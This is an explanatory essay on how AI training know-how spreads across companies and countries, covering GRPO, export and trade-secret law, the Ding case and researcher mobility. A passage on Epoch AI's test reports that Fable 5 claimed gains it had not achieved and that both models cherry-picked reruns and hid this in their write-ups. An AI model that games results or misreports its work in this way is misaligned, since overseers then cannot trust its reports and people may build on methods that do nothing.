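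After training a model on text, developers improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error. They have to choose problems that are neither too easy nor too hard and score the answers in a way the model can't exploit.

Outsiders hear least about failed experiments. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model was unusual because it described two approaches that hadn't worked: grading each step of an answer separately and searching through a tree of possible steps. Researchers who change jobs take this kind of knowledge with them without copying any files.

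### How one training method spread

DeepSeek trained R1 with a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which it had first described in February 2024 in a paper about a small mathematics model. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program scores each one. Training then makes the better answers more likely, according to this formula:

advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's scores

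Suppose two of eight answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the model shifts toward whatever it did in the two right answers.

Few people outside the field noticed the February paper. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI credited reinforcement learning but did not publish its method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Competitors now knew that the approach worked on a large scale. Just over four months later, on January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and a paper. R1's results were close to o1's, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how similar the methods are.

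Within days a graduate student at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect on a number game for about $30. Reproducing it on hard problems took longer. DeepSeek's paper, like the Dubbs patent, had left out important details. In March 2025 researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reported that when they applied GRPO to the same Qwen model DeepSeek had used, their version solved 30 percent of the contest problems, against 47 percent for DeepSeek's.

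The ByteDance team found four changes that raised the score to 50 percent in half as many training steps. Under the formula, if all eight answers to a problem are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing and the computation is wasted. One change was to discard those problems and draw new ones until every problem in the batch had both right and wrong answers. The team published the changes along with its code.

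By June 2025 both Alibaba and the French developer Mistral had described using versions of GRPO. The method had come into wide use sixteen months after it was first described, and only five months after the release of R1. ByteDance could work out what the R1 paper left out within about two months because it had its own chips and experienced staff. The machine shops at Podolsk had drawings of American refinery equipment but lacked the tools and the people to do the same.

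### Telling a foreigner

Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. This is called a deemed export, and an engineer can make one by answering a foreign colleague's question about the technology. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States.

The rules exclude two large categories: information that anyone can obtain, such as a paper posted online, and fundamental research, meaning research that is under no secrecy restrictions and whose results scientists normally publish. Such research does not have to take place at a university. A company that publishes a training method therefore usually frees it from export control, and rarely needs the government's permission to do so.

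Unpublished training methods are mostly uncontrolled too. The American control list covers technology for making advanced chips. Even the worldwide rule of January 2025, since repealed, covered some model weights but not the methods of training them. A Chinese citizen on a work visa can generally see an American laboratory's training code without a license. An employee who sent the same unpublished code to Zhipu would need one, because Zhipu is on the Entity List. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 went further than these rules by restricting foreigners' use of finished models.

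Trade-secret law covers more of what a laboratory knows. It protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, provided the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Stealing a trade secret is a federal crime. But a competitor may legally discover the same thing independently, and an employee who leaves may keep using general skills and experience. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are, does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

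### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In May 2022, while a young Chinese company was trying to recruit him, he began copying confidential files to a personal account. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, and he resigned from Google at the end of that year.

According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), the files described Google's AI chips, the network that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Ding had taken cluster engineering rather than the method for training a model. Prosecutors said the files let him "skip huge parts of the design process," as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports. Ding's lawyer replied that Ding had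 never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of that and threw out the espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The prosecution had relied partly on Ding's application to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai government. The theft convictions stand, though Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After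 IP Theft Trial*.

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Chhabria sentenced Ding on September 1 to one day less than a year. Ding also has to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. By comparison, an engineer who took more than 3,600 files on missile-detection technology from a California company got 46 months after pleading guilty to a single count, according to the US Department of Justice. The military use of that technology probably explains much of the difference.

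Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a Beijing investment firm) and three MiraclePlus funds under a 2023 law on trade-secret theft, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The restriction could matter more to MiraclePlus, which invests in many Chinese startups, than one founder's prison sentence.

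Ding's case fits the Bucy report's view that documents transfer less know-how than training does, since he had more than 2,000 pages and nobody has shown that he built anything with them. But he was arrested a few months after leaving Google, so we can't tell from his case what an experienced team could have done with the same files and two more years.

### Researchers who move

Researchers who legally change jobs probably carry more knowledge between companies than theft does. In early 2025 ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher at Google, to lead basic research on its models. In December 2025 Tencent named Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI, as its chief AI scientist. American companies also depend on Chinese-trained staff. Of the first eleven researchers Meta announced for its new superintelligence laboratory in mid-2025, seven were born in China.

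The think tank MacroPolo tracked authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and compared 2019 with 2022. Among roughly the top fifth of them:

| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from a Chinese university | 29% | 47% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

These figures come from a single conference and classify people by where they studied instead of by citizenship. China's share grew mostly because more of its graduates started their careers at home, not because Chinese researchers were leaving America in large numbers. Of 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, the Carnegie Endowment found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. A Hoover Institution study of DeepSeek's researchers also supports this explanation, because more than half of those it could trace had never left China to study or work.

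Both governments have restricted this movement. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for skilled workers from abroad. An earlier measure, the China Initiative, seems to have backfired. The Justice Department began this campaign against economic espionage in 2018 and investigated many academics. Departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 percent afterward, according to the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues. Their count covers all the sciences, and the pandemic disrupted the later years.

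In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States. Other reports said that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. Azneft had sent its chief executive to work in American oil fields because it had so much to learn, whereas the Chinese government presumably discourages these visits because it thinks its researchers know something worth protecting.

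### Can a model replace the visiting engineer?

The foreign engineers whom Soviet trusts hired answered questions, found faults and told crews what to try next. AI models already do some of this for people training other models. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, after a fairly vague instruction. But Sol did this inside OpenAI, where the company's code, data and chips were already in place.

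*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had to invent a training method better than a strong existing one. Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, then compared the results with a method that human researchers had published in January 2026, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the January paper.

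On a generous count, Sol's method produced 35 percent of the human method's gain. But it also slowed training, and when Epoch compared scores at equal running times and excluded work that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15 percent. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance, although the model reported that it had. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the lucky results. Fable 5 described this in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints," but its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted them.

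Epoch also tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the human paper in training, and Fable 5, which was given the full text. None of them matched the paper's result. ByteDance's engineers also fell short when they first tried DeepSeek's published method, but they found out what was missing.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, got a much more favorable result by testing a narrower skill. On eight research tasks, the model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote the code and ran it. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100. Jaffe and Sherburn also paid 24 human experts to attempt the tasks with the same coding system, and took the best human attempt on each task as the standard. They measured skill by how much chip time it saved:

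compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed ÷ chip time the model needed for the same score

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, so it would take about 17 hours to match what the best expert did in 40. The multiplier's margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months.

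The tasks gave the models quick and reliable scores, which real research often lacks. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, that drop could be chance. They also found that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was luck, which the best humans did from the start.

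Epoch's test asked for a new method, while a model could do well on TasteVal by combining and adjusting known ones. Jaffe and Sherburn had 540 of the models' final submissions classified, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so the tasks may not have called for invention. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI models with what scientists later published. The proposals matched the scientists' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

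A country trying to catch up mostly needs to make known methods work on its own chips, so TasteVal is closer to its situation. The Soviet crew at Batum didn't need a new way of making lubricating oil. But such a country also has to turn a published paper into a working result, and the models in Epoch's test fell short at this even when they had the text.

### Renting or downloading an expert

A state that wants this kind of help can rent the best models or download weaker ones. Renting gets it better help, but the seller's government can change the terms. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reported that in June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone and OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to "trusted partners." A laboratory that had built its work around either model would have been like a refinery whose foreign engineers had been called home. It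 would also have been sending its research problems to an American company.

Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model, but it will usually be some months old, which can slow research. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small pilot study in which METR, an organization that tests AI models, randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight. Anthropic released the two models only a few months apart, and Chinese open models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. The study covered only one task, so the slowdown from using an older model could be quite different in other work.

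AI advice may also weaken chip controls. If a laboratory designs experiments 2.3 times as efficiently, it can finish a series of them as quickly as if its chips were 2.3 times as fast. American laboratories get the same benefit and have newer models and more chips, so the advice may not help a laboratory behind them catch up. But it could help that laboratory reach a fixed goal, such as a model good enough to find software flaws, with the chips it already has.

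A state with few experts of its own would have the most trouble using such an adviser. Epoch's researchers found the inflated results because they knew how to check them. Someone without that knowledge might have accepted Fable 5's report and built on a method that did nothing. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of those newer models, nor any of four others, met Epoch's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work.

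### As hard to replace as the engineers at Batum?

The answers to the five questions differ greatly between old and new training methods. Dozens of laboratories in several countries can supply a method like GRPO, and much of it is published. But if a company discovered an improvement last month, only that company can supply it, and perhaps only a few of its employees understand it fully.

A training method is easy to copy once someone has written it as code, because the code runs the same way in Beijing as in San Francisco. A country that copies it still needs its own chips and data, and people who can tell why a training run is going wrong, but it doesn't have to bring those people in from abroad if it already has them. Controls on GRPO would come too late. A company can keep its next method secret from the day it finds it, but the o1 example suggests that such a lead may last only months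 once competitors see the results.

The crew at Batum apparently could not start a finished plant without its American engineers. Chinese laboratories do not depend on foreigners in that way. DeepSeek's staff, mostly trained in China, produced R1, and ByteDance's staff improved on the method. Losing access to American colleagues would probably slow these laboratories down but wouldn't stop them from training models.

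A country with no experienced teams is closer to Batum's position. It can run a downloaded model without outside help, though the crew at Batum could not run their plant that way. To train a competitive model of its own, it would still have to hire people who had done it before. AI advisers are reducing the number of people it would need, but the evidence from 2026 suggests it would need at least a few who could tell when the adviser was wrong.
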